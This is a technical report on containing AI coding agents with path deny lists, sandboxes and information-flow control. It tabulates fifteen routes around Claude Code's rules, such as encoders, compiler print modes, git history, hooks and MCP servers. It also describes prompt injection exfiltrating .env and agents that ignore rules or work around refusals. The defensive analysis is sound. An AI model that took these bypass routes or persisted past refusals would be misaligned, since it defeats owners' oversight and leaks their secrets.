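# Path-based deny lists and information-flow control for containing AI agents that use tools

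## What does it take to contain an agent that can read files and run commands?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The largest group of agents today writes software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run on a programmer's own machine, where they search a project, edit its files, and run its compilers and tests. The same machine usually holds things the programmer would rather the agent left alone, such as passwords, private keys or customer records. A common protection is a deny list, which names path or command patterns the agent may not use and allows everything else. Many of these patterns are globs, which are paths with wildcards. For example, `**/.env` matches every file named `.env` at any depth. Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in these files.

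A deny list names files, but its owner usually wants to protect the data inside them, which a program can copy into another file or repeat in an error message. Since the 1960s, computer security researchers have built mechanisms that do more than check file names. One is the sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network a process can reach. Another is information-flow control, which allows or blocks an action based on the labels of the data that may have influenced it. Whether an agent needs either depends on how it accesses files and on what its owner means by containing it.

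### From a request to the bytes in the context

A language model on its own only produces text. A program called the harness runs the model, executes its tool calls and applies permission rules. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer around the model. The harness also manages the context, which is the text the model receives at each step. The context holds the user's request, the standing instructions, and the file contents and command outputs from earlier steps.

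An agent has two kinds of tool. The harness itself implements the built-in tools, for operations such as reading, editing or searching a file. The shell tool runs any command line the agent writes, along with any programs that command starts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command the user could. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adds that such agents act with the user's privileges and may repeat the loop of tool call and result hundreds of times in a session.

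*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single file read through OpenAI's harness. The user has asked for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness combines this request with its instructions, a list of the available tools and a note on the working directory, and sends everything over the network to the server that runs the model. The reply contains a tool call, which consists of the name of the shell tool, a command that prints the README, the directory to run it in, and an identifier for the call. Nothing has opened the file yet. The harness then starts the command as a process on the user's machine. The operating system opens the file for that process, which prints the contents. The harness puts the printed text into a new item with the same identifier, appends the item to everything it sent before, and sends the whole list back to the server. The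 server converts the text into tokens, the integers a model works on, and the README is then in the model's context.

Codex sends the full conversation with each request, so once it has read a secret file, it sends the text again at every later step until the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute. The item that carries the file's contents has only a type, an identifier and the text, so it doesn't record which file the text came from or who may read it. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a plaintext file in the user's home directory so that a session can resume later. Reading a password file once can therefore leave a second copy of the password on disk. That copy is a derived file, one that holds content taken or computed from another, and a rule about the original path does not cover it.

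The harness can also stop a read more easily when the agent uses a built-in tool than when it uses the shell tool. With a built-in tool, the harness opens the file itself, so it can first compare the path with the deny list. With the shell tool, it can check only the command line. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine build command in a project with a malicious dependency, whose build script reads the user's private key even though the command line doesn't mention the key. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* make the general point that rules at the tool layer govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start.

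### Why an agent reads what it should not

The simplest cause of file misuse is a mistake. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, and found that the model had taken a wrong action in 130 of them. One agent, asked to find a file in the project, searched the entire home directory. Someone designing a defence against mistakes can assume that the agent is cooperative and that its errors aren't aimed at any particular target. A deny rule works fairly well in that case, because an agent that doesn't really need the blocked file will probably move on.

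Pressure to finish the task is harder to deal with. An agent that must make the tests pass may try another way to reach a blocked file. Zhong and colleagues have no separate category for this, but two of their categories are relevant. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it, and one agent explained that it gets "focused on solving the problem" and skips checking the rules. In 77 reports, the shell tool could be used to bypass a rule that covered only the built-in tools. In some of these, the harness refused a read that the agent could repeat through the shell. The repeated attempt is better evidence than an agent's account of its own motives, which is weak evidence, and it is enough for a designer, who has to assume that the agent means no harm but treats a refusal as an obstacle and is good at finding alternatives.

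An adversary can attack an agent through prompt injection, which is text in data the agent reads that steers it away from the user's instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes an attacker who has no direct access to the agent and controls only outside material that it may retrieve, such as a web page or a document. The survey calls this the most constrained of its threat models but still a highly realistic one. The agent may follow the attacker's instructions as willingly as it would the user's. A cautious defence assumes that once the agent has read hostile text, the attacker chooses its tool calls. The malicious build script is a similar threat, but it does not need to mislead the model.

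Zhong and colleagues found injection in only 21 of their reports, and secret leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations they classified, compared with 44% for overwriting and 39% for deletion. These figures show that each kind of failure happens, but they are poor guides to how often, because most of the reports are complaints on the software site GitHub, and users can only complain about what they notice. Users notice a deleted folder but often miss a stolen password, so leaks are probably more common than their share of the reports suggests.

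### Three goals under one word

"Containment" can mean that the model never sees the data, that the data never reaches an outsider, or that untrusted data never changes a protected file. The first two prevent unauthorized release of information, and the third prevents unauthorized modification. Saltzer and Schroeder drew this distinction in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), along with a third category, denial of use, such as crashing the machine. An agent requires two kinds of protection against release because the owner may trust the model with the data but not outsiders, or the reverse.

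The split is easy to overlook when the model runs on the user's machine, but when the model is hosted, whether a defence works depends on it. Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude Code runs locally but sends data over the network to reach the model, including all user prompts and model outputs, and Bolin's trace shows file contents being sent the same way in Codex. The context is therefore a sink, a place where the arrival of data matters, just as a stranger's web server is. Suppose a harness lets the agent read a password file and then blocks every command that contacts an unfamiliar address. The attacker may get nothing, but the password has still left the machine in the next request to the model provider. As Zhong and colleagues point out, an agent cannot unread a secret, so a rule that acts only on later uploads fails an owner who wanted the model never to see the data.

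How much this matters depends on the owner's terms with the provider. OpenAI, for instance, offers customers an option not to have their data retained. Many programmers will accept a provider seeing their own code, but they have no right to accept it for somebody else's. Codex also works with any server that offers the same interface, so an owner could run a suitable model in-house. The context then stays on the owner's machines, and the remaining risk is that something might send data out of them later.

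Protecting files from untrusted data is another separate problem. An agent may read a public web page with full permission, find an instruction in it, and rewrite a build script to follow it. A ban on uploads or on reading private files would not prevent this, because the agent does neither.

### Checking every access

The standard requirements for an access check come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat Anderson considered was a malicious user who already has legitimate access to the machine and can write programs on it. Anderson thought the controls of the day, which were meant to contain accidents, were useless against such a user. An agent with a shell tool that has just read a prompt injection is in much the same position, because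 it also has legitimate access and can write programs.

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, the idea that a system checks every reference a program makes to any other program, data or device against a list of what the program's user may do. The reference validation mechanism is the hardware and software that implement this idea. Anderson required it to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody could know that it met the first two requirements.

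The hardware of the HIS 635, a Honeywell machine of the period, confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a device, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended while it worked on the user's behalf. The check was sound, but the system did not always apply it. Counting the operating system as part of the protection mechanism would not have solved the problem, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. A harness that checks paths in its built-in tools but starts unchecked processes through the shell has the same flaw. Codex sandboxes its own shell tool, but Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers fall outside that sandbox and must enforce their own limits.

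Saltzer and Schroeder gave the second requirement its usual name, complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority. They extended it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and they were wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A neighbouring principle of theirs bears even more directly on deny lists. Access decisions should rest on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. A mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let something through, and in normal use it may escape notice. By this standard a deny list starts from the wrong default, however carefully its owner writes it. (Capabilities, unforgeable references that both name an object and carry the right to use it, start from the opposite one.)

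Even complete mediation controls only whether a program may open a file, not what the program does with the contents. Lampson (1973) addressed this second problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer calls somebody else's program, the service, and gives it the data it needs. The service may pass that data to the service's owner, generally without the customer noticing. The confinement problem is to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Lampson listed several ways the service could leak data, including a file the owner collects later, a message to another process, the bill for the service, and variations in machine load that a second program can measure. Forbidding the service to call any other program would be sufficient, but Lampson judged it quite impractical. He proposed a transitive rule instead, under which every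 program the service calls must be either trusted by the customer or confined too. Data can still leak through legitimate outputs such as the bill, and through covert channels, which were not designed to carry information. The customer must determine what goes into these channels, or accept some leakage and limit its rate.

In Lampson's terms, the user is the customer and the agent is the service. The transitive rule then applies to each compiler, test runner and script the agent starts, so confining the harness's own tools but not its child processes confines very little. Lampson also required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next, and a harness that saves its sessions to disk does not meet this requirement. The hosted model has the role Lampson gave to the operating system. The agent cannot work without it and the user cannot confine it, so the user has to decide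 whether to trust it.

### An example repository

Consider a company's billing project, in which the owner wants an agent to work and has three things to protect.

The file `.env` holds the password that the tests need to log in to a test database. The model can write tests, run them and read the results without seeing the password, so the owner wants the test process, but not the model, to read the file.

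The directory `vendor/tariff/` holds source code that the company licenses from another firm, on terms that forbid showing it to third parties, including the model provider. The compiler must read all of it to build the product. The agent has to start the build and, if it fails, read the compiler's error messages, which often quote the offending line.

The table `data/customers.csv` lists customers with their addresses and payments. The agent's job is to find out why customers leave. The model has to see the rows to do this, and the owner's contract with the provider permits it. The agent also reads public web pages about competitors' prices, and any of those pages may contain a prompt injection. The owner wants no customer's data to reach an outsider and no text from a web page to change the table.

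The owner first considers a deny list with the patterns `**/.env`, `vendor/tariff/**` and `data/customers.csv`. If the list applies to every process the agent starts, the tests cannot log in, the build stops and the analysis cannot start. If it applies only to the built-in tools, the tests and the build still run, but any other program the agent starts can also access those files.

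## How do coding agents apply a list of forbidden paths?

The owner of the billing project might begin by forbidding the agent to read any file called `.env`, where the passwords are kept. In Claude Code, this takes one line, `Read(.env)`, in the `deny` list of a settings file. How much protection that line gives depends on the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses and finds that their protections vary widely. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, limits only the cost and number of steps of a run. Codex has policy rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and an operating-system sandbox on three platforms.

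### Matching one rule against one path

Claude Code takes its pattern syntax from gitignore, the format in which the version-control program Git lists files to ignore. A single star matches text within one folder or file name, and a double star crosses folders. A bare file name matches at any depth, so `Read(.env)` and `Read(**/.env)` do the same thing. As Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explained in May 2026, both cover every `.env` in the current directory and below it, but not one in a parent directory or another project. `Read(//**/.env)` covers the whole machine, because the double slash stands for the root of the filesystem. A single slash does not. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, `Read(/secrets/**)` in a user's personal settings protects a folder inside `~/.claude`, Claude Code's configuration directory, and not the project's `secrets` folder. None of these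 `.env` patterns matches `.env.local`, a common name for a second file of passwords.

The agent may also request the file through a symbolic link, which is a directory entry that points to another file. Claude Code checks deny rules against both the requested path and the file it leads to, and blocks the read if either matches. An allow rule has to match both. When a tool opens the approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place. In August 2026, GitHub stated that GitHub Copilot's exclusions did not apply to symbolic links.

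When several rules match the same path, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, which prompt the user, and then the allow rules, and applies the first match. More specific rules don't take priority. If the owner denies `vendor/tariff/**` and allows `vendor/tariff/README.md`, Claude Code still blocks the README. To make an exception, the owner adds a second deny entry whose pattern begins with an exclamation mark. For example, `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every name ending in `.env` except `sample.env`. The exception has to come after the rule it relaxes, in the same settings file, and it can't reopen part of a folder that a rule blocks as a whole.

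A deny rule in one settings file overrides an allow rule in any other, so a company can impose a rule that its developers can't lift. By November 2026, however, a type of extension that Anthropic calls a mod could approve a tool call that a deny rule would block, unless the machine had company-managed settings or the user had logged in with a Team or Enterprise account.

Codex settles conflicts the other way. In OpenAI's *Permissions*, as it stood in July 2026, the more specific entry wins, and deny takes precedence only between entries for the same path. A profile that denies `~/Documents` but grants writing in `~/Documents/codex` therefore allows writing in the inner folder. Claude Code's sandbox has its own settings, separate from the permission rules, and there too the narrower path wins, according to Anthropic's sandbox documentation of October 2026. A single slash means the root of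 the filesystem in the sandbox settings, but not in the permission rules. The same list can therefore protect different files depending on which of the two it is in.

If a deny rule names a whole tool, Claude Code removes the tool from the context, so the model doesn't know it could have used it. If the rule names a path, the tool stays and the harness refuses the call when the model makes it, so the agent learns that something at that path is off limits. Docker's agent, as documented in August 2026, hides the files themselves. It leaves names that match its ignore file out of directory listings, skips those files in searches and refuses direct reads. Hiding a file gives fewer clues to an agent that keeps trying to get around refusals, but it can mislead an honest agent. For example, if `.env` is hidden, an agent that searches for a setting stored only there will find nothing and may conclude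 that the setting doesn't exist.

### Three places to check the rule

Zhong and colleagues divide the protections in current harnesses into policies on built-in tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes. Any of the three can apply the `.env` pattern, but each blocks different things.

A deny list is easiest to apply to a built-in tool, because the model supplies the path as a separate argument and the harness compares it with the forbidden pattern before opening anything.

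The harness has to work out which files a shell command refers to. Claude Code splits the line at the operators that join commands and removes wrappers such as `timeout`, which run another command. It then looks for programs it recognises as reading or writing files, such as `cat`, `head` and `sed`, and for files named as a command's input or output. If one of the files is `.env`, the deny rule applies. If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, or the command is longer than 10,000 characters, it asks the user before running it.

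Even with careful parsing, the harness checks only the text of a command. Anthropic states that the path rules don't apply to a command that searches a folder without naming the files in it, or to a script that opens the file itself. Rules that forbid a particular program have a similar weakness. They match the way Claude usually writes the command, and Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The underlying reason, according to Zhong and colleagues, is that different commands can have the same effect, and the same program can have different effects depending on its arguments and environment. Adding more rules doesn't solve this, though some lists are already long. The default filter for Copilot in the editor VS Code has 122 rules and takes up 5,600 lines of code.

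The operating system can apply the rule later, when a process tries to open the file. The rule then applies regardless of how the agent wrote the command or which program opens the file, and it also covers any processes the command starts. But a sandbox around shell commands doesn't contain the harness, which runs outside it and opens files for the built-in tools. A rule that exists only in the sandbox can therefore stop a compiler from reading `.env` but still let the agent read it with the built-in read tool.

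Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses on these three protections in a paper published in September 2026. The table below is a shortened version of theirs. "Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside.

| Harness | Rules the owner can set for built-in tools | Default filter on shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
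| Claude Code | By path and by tool | About 150 rules | Opt-in |
| Codex CLI | None | 120 rules | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | By path and by tool | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI | By tool | 75 rules | Opt-in |
| Cursor | Best-effort blocklist | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | None | 122 rules | Opt-in |

Claude Code and OpenCode have the most precise path rules of the harnesses, but they don't sandbox shell commands by default. Codex and Cursor turn on a sandbox by default but offer less control, or none, over the built-in tools.

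### What the vendors include and leave out

In Claude Code, a `Read(.env)` deny rule stops the read tool from opening the file and the main editing tools from changing it. Claude Code also tries to apply the rule to the search tools, files the user mentions in a prompt and text shared by a connected editor, but Anthropic describes this as best-effort. Once the owner turns on the sandbox, Claude Code adds the rule to the sandbox's restrictions, but an entry in the sandbox's own `denyRead` list has no effect on the read tool. University of Vermont guidance from August 2026 recommends a centrally managed deny rule for paths Claude should never touch, because users can't override such a rule but can widen what the sandbox lets commands read.

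Turning on the sandbox without writing any rules does little to protect secrets, because commands inside it can read almost the whole machine by default and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files. Some programs also run outside the sandbox, including hooks (the owner's own scripts) and local MCP servers (separate programs that give the agent extra tools). If a command fails in the sandbox, the model may request to run it again outside. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the owner has configured it to stop. In the billing project, the combined rule also prevents the tests from accessing their database.

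Codex uses an operating-system sandbox to enforce forbidden paths. Its permission profiles, still in beta in July 2026, accept entries such as `"**/*.env" = "deny"` and apply them to commands that run in the sandbox. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to find the matching files before the sandbox starts, and OpenAI tells owners who use an unlimited `**` pattern to set how many folder levels to scan. With a limit of three, a matching file deeper in the project is unprotected, and one that appears after the scan probably is too. OpenAI leaves MCP servers, app connectors, browser tools and commands that the user has approved to run outside the sandbox to other controls.

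The restriction may not have worked earlier in the year. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for its own users, warned that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of its configuration. The warning predates the July documentation and may no longer hold, but it is a good reason to test a rule before relying on it.

Cursor reads its patterns from a file called `.cursorignore`. Cursor's help page *Ignore files* (September 2026) states that the agent can't access ignored files but that terminal commands and MCP tools may still be able to read them. In the forum thread *Clarification request* (May 2026), Cursor's staff explain that the built-in tools always check the file and that the sandbox also applies it to shell commands. The agent can't edit `.cursorignore` to loosen its own restrictions. But the sandbox applies the list only in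 projects that use Git. Staff called this expected behaviour in a July reply in the thread *.cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*.

According to its help page, Cursor ignores `.env` files by default. But in the spring, a staff member replied in *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore* that the default list applied only to indexing, in which Cursor prepares a project for search, and not to the agent's read tool. Cursor may have fixed this since, but adding `**/.env` to `.cursorignore` is safer than relying on the default.

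GitHub calls its list content exclusion, and repository or company administrators set it for everyone. It first applied to code suggestions and chat, and support in agents has been uneven. In August 2026, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* said that neither Copilot's command-line version nor its Agent mode in code editors supported the feature. On 2 September, GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced support in the command-line version and the Copilot app, but did not mention Agent mode in editors. GitHub promised that Copilot won't use excluded files as context, but didn't say whether that includes the output of shell commands. In August, GitHub had also warned that an editor might indirectly give Copilot information about an excluded file, such as the types and definitions in its code. For the company that licenses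 `vendor/tariff/`, that could be a breach even if Copilot never opens the source files.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, also has an ignore file, `.geminiignore`, which uses gitignore syntax (s-celles, *Agent Ignore Files*). The policies that Zhong and colleagues found in Gemini CLI apply to whole tools, so an owner could use them to restrict reading in general but not to block only `.env`. By default, the built-in tools can't open files outside the project, which protects a private key in the user's home directory but not a password file inside the project. The sandbox is opt-in, so a default session has no operating-system check to back up these protections.

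### Asking the user

An ask rule is a less strict alternative to a deny rule. When the agent tries to read a matching file, the harness pauses and prompts the user to approve or refuse the request. This would suit `customers.csv`, which the agent needs for one job but not for most others. But ask rules can also miss some reads. In Claude Code, an ask rule on a folder triggers a prompt when the agent uses the built-in search tool on that folder, but not when it searches the parent folder, even if the results include the same files.

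The larger problem is the user's attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably reasonable, but Anthropic also found that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. This is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users avoid it either by setting up the sandbox, which takes work, or by turning off all prompts, which is unsafe in most situations. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, though they also interrupted the agent more often.

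Even an attentive user can't tell from a build command which files it will open. Anthropic has tried to show users fewer permission prompts so that they give the rest more attention. Its sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. Its auto mode passes many approval decisions to a second model, which stops about 83% of the actions in which Claude goes further than it should. This helps, but the rest get through, so auto mode can't replace a firm rule on a file the agent must never read.

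### Where a deny list works well

A deny rule needs no further work from the user once it is set up. The harness only has to compare two strings before a tool call. This needs no help from the operating system, so deny rules work on native Windows, where Claude Code has no sandbox. A colleague can read a dozen patterns in a minute and spot a missing one. The project can keep the list under version control so that every developer gets the same one. A deny rule is also much more reliable than an instruction in the prompt, because the harness applies it whether or not the model takes it into account.

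The list is most useful against accidents. An agent that is new to a project often opens the configuration files to learn how the project is set up, usually with the read tool. The rule blocks that read every time, so a password in those files never enters the context.

A deny list works only if the product recognises it, and a list in the wrong file can fail without warning. Claude Code, for example, ignores a file named `.claudeignore`, even though the name follows the same pattern as `.cursorignore` and `.geminiignore`. s-celles points out that a team that changes products may expose its secrets because the new agent looks for a different file. The team can test its list by putting a made-up password in a file the list should cover, then asking the agent to read that file, once with the built-in tool and once through the shell.

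## How does data from a forbidden file still reach the agent?

Reading a made-up password once with the built-in tool and once through the shell tests two routes to a file. An agent has many more, and some never use the path in the rule. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) set out to classify these routes for a program that simulates fluid flow. Some files in such a program describe materials and chemical reactions, and a research group may not have published them yet or may hold them under licences that forbid passing on the algorithms. The program doesn't build without those files, so the compiler has to read them. Roy wanted an agent to edit the code, build it and fix the errors without reading the protected files itself. The owner of the billing project wants the same for `vendor/tariff/`.

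Roy counts a file as read when its bytes reach the model's context or the session transcript by any route, including a hook or an MCP server. The one exception is the output of an ordinary build, because the agent needs the compiler's error messages, which may quote a protected line. When the file is opened, a read by the compiler looks the same as a read by the agent, because the compiler runs under the agent's user account, inside the agent's container, as a child of the agent's shell. The two reads differ in why the program opens the file and where the bytes go afterwards. The compiler turns them into object code on the same machine, while a read by the agent puts them into a context that is sent off the machine.

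### Six classes of route

The simplest way around a path rule is to use a program that the rule doesn't cover. Encoders, file-comparison tools and language interpreters can all print a file, and the shell can do it without starting another program. Freitag, a developer and security practitioner, tried this on Claude Code in August 2025 with a rule that denied reading `.env`. Claude Code ran a file-comparison program without asking the user, and the program printed the file. By October, a newer version detected the denied file in the command and prompted the user. That detection doesn't help when the command doesn't name the file, because there is no check when a process opens it.

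Several paths can also lead to the same file. A file has a relative and an absolute path, it may have symbolic links, and some filesystems ignore case. One of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describes deny rules that blocked relative paths but not the absolute paths to the same files. Two others describe vulnerabilities in Cursor, where changing the case of a path bypassed the protection on configuration files. To prevent this, the harness needs to work out which file a path leads to and check that file. Claude Code does this for symbolic links, but a harness that checks before a command starts can miss a link that the command creates.

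When an agent searches a folder for a phrase, the search program chooses which files to open, so it can return lines from a forbidden file that the agent never named. If the search uses an index, those lines come from text that another process read and stored earlier. A deny rule added after that doesn't remove the stored lines, which remain until something rebuilds the index. The harness would have to check the results as well as the request, by tracking the path each line came from and dropping lines from forbidden files. File names can get through even when the contents don't. In another of the reports, the coding agent Cline marked ignored files with a lock symbol but still sent all their paths to the model.

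The owner must let some programs, including the compiler, read the file, and those programs can then print it. Compilers have modes that output the source code instead of compiling it. A build tool can do more, because it runs whatever commands its recipe contains, and an agent that can edit the recipe can choose those commands. In the billing project, a failing test might print the database password from `.env`. No check on opening the file can prevent this, because the program is supposed to open it. Preventing it would require a check on how much of the file the program may return. Roy points out that this is a matter of releasing information, which rules on who may open a file don't control.

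Other routes go through a derived file. Version-control programs such as Git keep earlier revisions of a project's files in their own store and can print one without going through the file's current path. In the billing project, this exposes `vendor/tariff/` and `customers.csv` if the team commits them. Most teams tell Git to ignore `.env`, so its contents are in the history only if someone once committed it by mistake. Compiled code is also a derived file, and it contains numerical constants and routine names from the source, plus file paths and line tables if the build includes debugging information. Roy accepts this because the executable is the purpose of the build, and notes that leaving out the debugging information and stripping the names reduces the leak to the constants. To block derived files in general, the system would need a record that connects each copy to its original, which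 a path rule can't store.

Finally, a helper outside the sandbox may read the file and pass on its contents. Anthropic lists hooks, local MCP servers, plugin monitors, and language servers, which read source code to supply definitions and error messages. All of these helpers run with the user's full access. The harness can check the requests it sends to a helper, but nothing checks which files the helper then opens.

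Settings that look harmless can also let shell commands run outside the sandbox. If the owner exempts a program that runs a file from the project, Claude can edit that file and then run it without restrictions. An allow rule for a command also lets Claude rerun it outside the sandbox, without a prompt, after it has failed inside. An owner who wrote the rule to save a few clicks may not realise this.

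### Fifteen routes in one deployment

Roy classified fifteen routes against the configuration in use. That configuration combined Claude Code's permission rules and sandbox with a container and a file of plain-language instructions. Two routes are direct reads that any deny list would cover. Others come from a 2003 catalogue of indirect paths to a resource, Anthropic's statements about what the sandbox does not cover, Roy's earlier articles, and a public demonstration with the same agent. The remaining three follow from the rules themselves.

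The container blocks none of the fifteen, because it gives the agent access to the project folder, which contains every protected file. The instructions state the full rule but can't enforce it, so only the permission rules and the sandbox could block any of the fifteen.

| What refuses the read | Routes | Which routes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | A direct read; an encoder that turns the file into text |
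| Sandbox only | 7 | An interpreter; three features of the shell; a symbolic link; two other ways to start a listed program |
| Permission rules only | 1 | The built-in read tool |
| Neither | 5 | The compiler in a printing mode; a build recipe; version-control history; an MCP server; a hook |

Neither mechanism can replace the other, and using both still leaves a third of the routes open. Only the sandbox blocks seven of the routes, because name matching fails when the command contains no program name to match, names a different program, or omits the protected path. In the five routes that neither mechanism blocks, a program that the owner has already allowed reads the file. Roy considers the compiler the most important of these. The command includes the protected path as plainly as a direct read would, but the build can't work unless the compiler may open the file. The sandbox can allow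 this only by exempting the build commands by name, and that exemption applies whatever the compiler then does with the contents.

Roy traces the difficulty to purpose-based access control, in which the decision to allow access depends on what the access is for. The literature describes three ways for a system to determine that purpose. It can ask the requester, which requires trusting the requester completely. It can register each program for a fixed purpose, which doesn't suit programs that serve several. Or it can infer the purpose, which is hard to do accurately. Using the instruction file is equivalent to asking the requester. Exempting the build is equivalent to registering a program that has several purposes, since a compiler can both build code and print it.

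The table relies on careful reasoning more than on measurement. It has 60 cells, covering four protections and fifteen routes. The container and instructions columns make up 30 of those cells, and each column has the same value in every row. Of the 30 cells that could differ, Roy read four directly from the rules and took five from Anthropic's documentation. He inferred the other 21 from that documentation or from how shells work. Nobody else checked the classification.

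In July 2026, Roy tried only two routes, the direct read and the encoder, on a set of decoy files, and the harness blocked both at the first attempt. These are the two routes that both mechanisms should block, so the trial didn't test any of the gaps. Roy didn't run the other thirteen because a success on the real files would have disclosed them, and a failure would have shown only that one version of one command didn't work. But a success on the decoy files would have confirmed a gap without disclosing anything. Anyone who repeats the exercise should start by trying those thirteen routes on decoy files.

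Some of the cells may also be out of date. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, recent versions of Claude Code check a file that the shell feeds to a command as input, a route that Roy says the permission rules don't block. That would move one route from "sandbox only" to "both" without affecting the five that neither blocks. The table also has no row for searching a whole folder, and another author might divide the routes into different classes, so "five out of fifteen" is not the chance that an attempt succeeds.

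Roy expects three of the conclusions to hold for any agent that runs programs on a user's behalf. Matching the text of a command doesn't check which files the command opens. A rule that names a path can't specify which program may read it. And if child processes inherit a permission, the system can't distinguish the build from whatever started it. All three seem right and don't depend on the disputed cells, but they assume Roy's position as an ordinary user, who can't change the harness or the operating system's security policy. An administrator has more options. An ordinary user could still put the files under a second account and let a separate program, a broker, run the build, though Roy regards this as only an approximation of the rule.

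### Can the owner complete the list?

Adding entries to a deny list would be a workable fix if missing entries were its only problem. Roy kept adding them for five weeks of ordinary use, while the two protected paths stayed the same.

| Version of the list | Rules | New command names | Command names in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | | 10 |
| Revision 1 | 488 | 118 | 128 |
| Revision 2 | 540 | 13 | 141 |
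| Revision 3 | 556 | 4 | 145 |
| Revision 4 | 586 | 0 | 145 |

The quick fall in new names to zero shows only that Roy had stopped thinking of new programs or running into them, not that the list was nearly complete. Estimating how many were still missing would require a representative sample of all the programs that can read a file, and ordinary work doesn't provide one because it uses the same few programs repeatedly. An agent looking for another way to read the file after a refusal will use the programs that aren't on the list. The number of such programs can also grow, because each package the agent installs can bring new ones, and the agent can write its own script, which no list could have named in advance.

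The fourth revision, which added 30 rules but no names, is a more direct reason for doubt. Fifteen commands already on the list had rules for the protected directory but not for the single protected file, because the script that generated the rules kept separate lists of commands for the two targets. These gaps were still open at the third revision, when the number of names had almost stopped growing. Each rule covers one command and one target, so the owner can't state once that both targets need the same protection. Roy now generates all the rules from a single inventory of targets, which fixes this fault.

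A longer list wouldn't close the five routes that neither mechanism covers. The owner could forbid the compiler, the build tool and the version-control program, but then the agent couldn't do the job. A longer list is also harder to check, and nobody is likely to spot a missing entry among 586.

### Evidence from public reports

Roy's table shows which routes should be open, and the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied show that agents have used several. The researchers took 205 reports from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's vulnerability database. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had requested the destructive action. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). Of the 290, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing that it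 had done damage.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to work out their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, so they could compare its labels with theirs on the first 100. They reviewed the other 190 by hand, refining the definitions as they went. This is a reasonable way to sort a varied collection, although a reviewer who sees a suggested label first may be inclined to accept it.

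The harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and the user to 105. These add up to far more than 290 because one report can have several causes. Three of the causes concern the protections described in the previous section:

- In one of the 77 reports of the shell bypassing a rule on the built-in tools, `.cursorignore` protected a file of private keys, and Cursor's agent used shell commands to read and write it.
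- In 52 reports, a command filter missed the effect of a command. Some attackers exploited this by changing the arguments of an allowed program.
- In 41, a sandbox didn't fit the work. It blocked legitimate tests, builds or use of the graphics processor, or it left sensitive files within reach.

In one report, a web page with hidden instructions led a Google agent to read `.env` through the shell, despite a restriction on the file, and then send the passwords out through a browser. The owner of the billing project faces the same risk, because the agent there also reads public web pages.

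These counts can't be read as rates, because nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports come from. The 77 also include cases where the agent used the shell to carry out writes or deletions that had been blocked, so not all of them are leaks. The collection also contains feature requests and complaints about frozen approval prompts, in which no agent reached anything it shouldn't have. Some of the faults may since have disappeared, as the one Freitag found has.

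The study probably undercounts the hidden routes in particular. A user who reads the transcript can see a shell command that opens `.env`, but may never learn which files an MCP server has read. In 8% of the reports where the user's awareness is known, the user remained unaware of the harm, and security researchers reported it.

The reports are better evidence of what an agent may do after a refusal. In a harmless case Freitag saw, a rule blocked a shell command for creating a file, and Claude Code announced that it would use its write tool instead, which is usually what a user would want. More seriously, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) found that Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions to reach the data behind them, though the cases had minimal real-world impact. The same persistence makes an agent useful when a build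 fails, so owners can't expect it to stop trying when a deny list blocks it.

### What the refusals blocked

Rules can fail to stop a forbidden read and still block permitted work. Roy searched seven weeks of session transcripts from June and July 2026 for the harness's refusal message and found 64 refusals. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line, and the harness refused the whole line although only one command had triggered a rule. In a typical example, the line deleted an old build folder, configured a new build and compiled it. Only the deletion triggered a rule, but the other two steps were blocked as well.

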